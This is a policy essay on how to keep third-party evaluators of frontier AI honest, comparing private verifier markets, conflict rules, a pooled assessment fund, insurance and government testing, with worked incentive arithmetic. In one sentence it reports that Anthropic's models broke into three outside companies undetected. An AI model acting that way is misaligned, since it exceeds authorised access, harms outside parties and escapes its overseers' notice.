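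The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees the same day. In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as introduced but not enacted.

Leading AI companies and the Trump administration have endorsed a "voluntary accord" on outside evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues treat it as self-regulation, in which companies continue to choose and pay their own evaluators, and warn that it could devalue independent verification. A company can leave a voluntary accord without breaking any law, so an evaluator that upsets a company has little protection beyond its contract.

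### The case for competing private verifiers

Supporters of IVOs think governments are badly placed to write detailed safety rules for AI. In AI Frontiers' summary of their argument, legislators understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and fixed rules soon go out of date. The law professor Gillian Hadfield has therefore proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the required outcome and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to achieve it. Fathom, a nonprofit that turned a related proposal into model legislation, praises the FRONTIER Act for letting verifiers improve their methods while the government keeps the power to revoke their licences.

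In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) add that a market would build expertise outside the AI companies. They point to an incident in which Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies without anybody noticing. The public learned of it only because Anthropic chose to disclose it months later, in the summer of 2026. Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield argue that groups such as METR and Apollo Research already have much of the necessary skill but lack a system that requires and rewards their work.

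The case for outside expertise is strong, but competition helps only if verifiers compete to be accurate. Rating agencies and inspection stations became more lenient when they competed for applicants who wanted a pass. Fathom proposes to prevent this by threatening verifiers with the loss of their licence, but that threat is weaker than it sounds because there are so few very large developers.

Suppose that an IVO has n clients, each worth V in future profit. Losing one client costs V, while losing the licence costs n·V. If a harsh assessment drives away the client with probability s, and officials discover a wrong pass with probability p, the wrong pass pays when

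s·V > p·n·V, or s > n·p.

If s is 10 percent, an IVO with four clients is better off being honest only if officials catch more than one wrong pass in 40, compared with one in 10,000 for an IVO with 1,000 clients. Disasters are too rare to expose one wrong pass in 40, so Commerce would have to search for bad assessments.

### Disclosure and conflict rules

Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to reduce what an evaluator can gain by pleasing a developer. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, proposed a standard called AEF-1. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), it sets minimum conditions for access to models, for pay that depends on results, and for when evaluators should step aside. Kalkar and colleagues endorse similar guidance that would exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer or has immediate family who do. They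 would also ban IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, as American law bans financial auditors from selling some other services to their clients.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contract terms and compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, so that a developer cannot shop for an evaluator that asks for less. It also recommends a mandatory cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and evaluators, in either direction. A member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic while assessing it, which this rule would have prevented.

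The proposal also grades audits on four levels of assurance. At the first level, the best current practice, the evaluator relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, the evaluator sees more private information and examines the company as a whole. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, but an auditor at the fourth could rule out serious deception by the company. Projects can present a narrow smart-contract audit as thorough, and publishing the assurance level would make it harder for AI developers to do the same.

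A ban on selling other services can greatly reduce V. Suppose that an evaluator makes $2 million a year from assessing a developer and $10 million from advising it, with s at 10 percent and p at 2 percent. The penalty needed to deter a wrong pass is $60 million with the advisory work and $10 million without it. The ban would still leave some financial interests in place. For example, a ban on advising Anthropic would not affect what Accenture earns from selling other companies consulting work that uses Anthropic's model.

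Rules for auditors also have a poor record when nobody checks the auditors' work. Gujarat certified its pollution auditors and limited how long they could serve one plant, but false reports were still common. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. It would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies. Such a body could raise p if it repeats some of the evaluators' tests as well as inspecting their paperwork.

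### A fund that assigns and pays evaluators

A pooled fund would go further because companies would no longer pay their evaluators directly. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose an AI Assessment Fund run by an independent nonprofit. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and move them to a different company after a set period.

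A company that spent $40 billion in a year would owe

0.0005 × $40 billion = $20 million.

Koivula and Tlaie put the range at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, which they compare with the audit fees of large American corporations. The payment depends on spending, so a developer could not reduce it by finding an easier evaluator, and evaluators could not increase it by adding rounds.

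If a skilled evaluator costs $10,000 a week, $20 million pays for 2,000 weeks of work, or about 73 assessments the size of METR's November study of Anthropic. If each evaluator works 45 weeks a year, that is 44 full-time people for one company. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo Research's team at OpenAI have six people each. Computing for the tests would use some of the money, but the fund would probably run short of qualified people before it ran short of money.

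The plan's weak point is that companies would join voluntarily. Koivula and Tlaie suggest starting the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A company that disliked its evaluators' findings could stop contributing, so the fund would risk losing a client even if the evaluators did not. Kalkar and colleagues see a similar weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's content decisions. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta to add more.

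Kalkar and colleagues would make the payments compulsory, as they are for the PCAOB. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote its evaluation, and such organisations might receive money from the fund, but their plan is the most detailed of the proposals. It would work as follows:

1. A law would require companies to pay in advance. Fees would vary with the expected workload, including how complex the assessment is and how much has changed since the last one.
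2. Qualified IVOs would bid for an assessment by submitting a plan that states the question, the methods and the evidence they need.
3. A committee would reject inadequate plans before comparing prices, and would use rotation or competition to choose among the rest. The developer could object to an IVO's conflict of interest or lack of skill, but could not pick a replacement.
4. The fund would pay as the IVO collected the data, delivered its evidence and submitted its report. The IVO would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.
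5. A separate oversight body would review some assessments at random, along with the most important ones and those that drew credible complaints. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original IVO could veto.

An arbitrator would settle disagreements between a developer and an IVO about access. An IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding information.

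This plan changes who chooses evaluators, how they earn their fees, and how likely a wrong pass is to be found. Of the four remedies, it is the closest to the package that made Gujarat's auditors more honest. It lacks a bonus for accuracy, though IVOs with better reviews would get more work. Staged payments reward evaluators for finishing, so an evaluator could still save money by doing too little. If a proper assessment costs $1 million, a careless one costs $300,000, and losing official approval costs $5 million, an evaluator gains by being careless until the chance of discovery reaches 14 percent. If every repeat assessment exposed careless work, the oversight body would have to repeat about one assessment in seven to remove that gain. Kalkar and colleagues do not set a rate for repeats. Gujarat's trial repeated one reading in five.

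The shortage of evaluators would also limit what assignment can achieve. Kalkar and colleagues cite research finding that the current pool is small and overlaps heavily with AI companies' staff and contractors. If only two teams can test a model's knowledge of virology, a developer knows it will get one of them, whoever chooses. The fund would therefore spend part of its money on training and new entrants.

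An evaluator assigned at random might know nothing about the risk in question, so the committee would select for skill before using rotation. Frequent rotation also wastes knowledge, because each new team has to learn how the company works. A fixed term of several years, which the developer could neither shorten nor renew, would let evaluators use what they had learned without having to please the developer. The evidence from Italian town audits supports ruling out renewal.

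### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes a different way to discourage leniency: making developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the risk loses money when a claim arrives. The insurer might hire the evaluator itself, and the evaluator would then have a client that wants an accurate answer.

For example, an insurer might sell a developer $1 billion of cover. If the chance of a full claim is 1 percent a year, the cover costs the insurer $10 million a year on average. If the insurer accepted a lenient estimate of 0.2 percent and charged $2 million, it would lose $8 million a year on average. It might do this to win a customer, but if it understood the risk it would not do so for long, even if no regulator discovered the mistake.

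The arrangement has worked for more ordinary dangers. Koivula and Tlaie write that a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that inspected and insured steam boilers. The association became the first of the inspection bodies now known as TÜV. Boilers were numerous and exploded often enough for insurers to learn which precautions worked.

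Insurers have almost no such record for AI catastrophes. Suppose they have observed frontier developers for a combined 20 company-years without a catastrophe. If every company had the same annual risk, that record would be unsurprising at a risk of 0.1 percent, but it would still occur about 5 percent of the time at a risk of 14 percent. Across that range, the average cost of $1 billion in cover goes from $1 million to about $140 million a year. Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers lack a trusted outside basis for judging these risks, so insurers would need good evaluations before insurance could improve them.

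Very large losses also weaken the incentive, because an insurer that owes at most $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether an accident causes $1 billion or $50 billion of damage. Koivula and Tlaie also note that AI risks may be global and systemic, so one failure could produce claims against many insurers at once. They consider clear liability laws essential, because an insurer pays little for harm that courts do not attribute to the developer.

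Insurance therefore seems better suited to frequent, limited harms than to the catastrophes covered by the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends, as modest first steps, that governments settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies and require the frontier companies they buy from to carry explicit cover.

### Testing by government institutes

A public institute can test models without taking a fee from the developer. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings (NIST, 2026). Officials can therefore compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons,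 which most private evaluators cannot do.

The agreements are voluntary, so CAISI, like an unpaid private evaluator, has some reason to avoid offending developers whose models it wants to test. Only a legal duty to submit models would reduce s to zero.

Outsiders also have little way to check the government's work. At a White House meeting on 4 August, leading AI companies reviewed a voluntary framework for examining models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Only companies that might take part would know the details. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy. It is reasonable to keep weapons tests secret, but when the procedure is secret too, it is hard to tell whether officials treat every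 company alike.

Political pressure could push the results in either direction. A government racing a foreign rival may want its own companies to pass quickly, and one that dislikes a particular company may want to find fault with it. Policy has already shifted several times. Dave and colleagues note that the United States required reports from developers until 2025. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the new agreements as a sharp change from an approach that put rapid innovation first. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that whoever oversees IVOs may need protection from political shifts, budget restrictions and government salary caps. An institute that tests models itself would face the same problems, especially when it competes with AI companies for staff.

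A government institute could also check private evaluators instead of replacing them. American insurance regulators do this by comparing private credit ratings with their own valuation office's grades. If six developers each had two assessments a year, repeating a tenth of them at random would mean about one repeat a year. If a repeat always exposed a wrong pass, a wrong pass would have a 10 percent chance of being discovered, four times the chance needed to make honesty more profitable for the IVO with four clients. A small institute could manage one repeat a year, even if it took several months.
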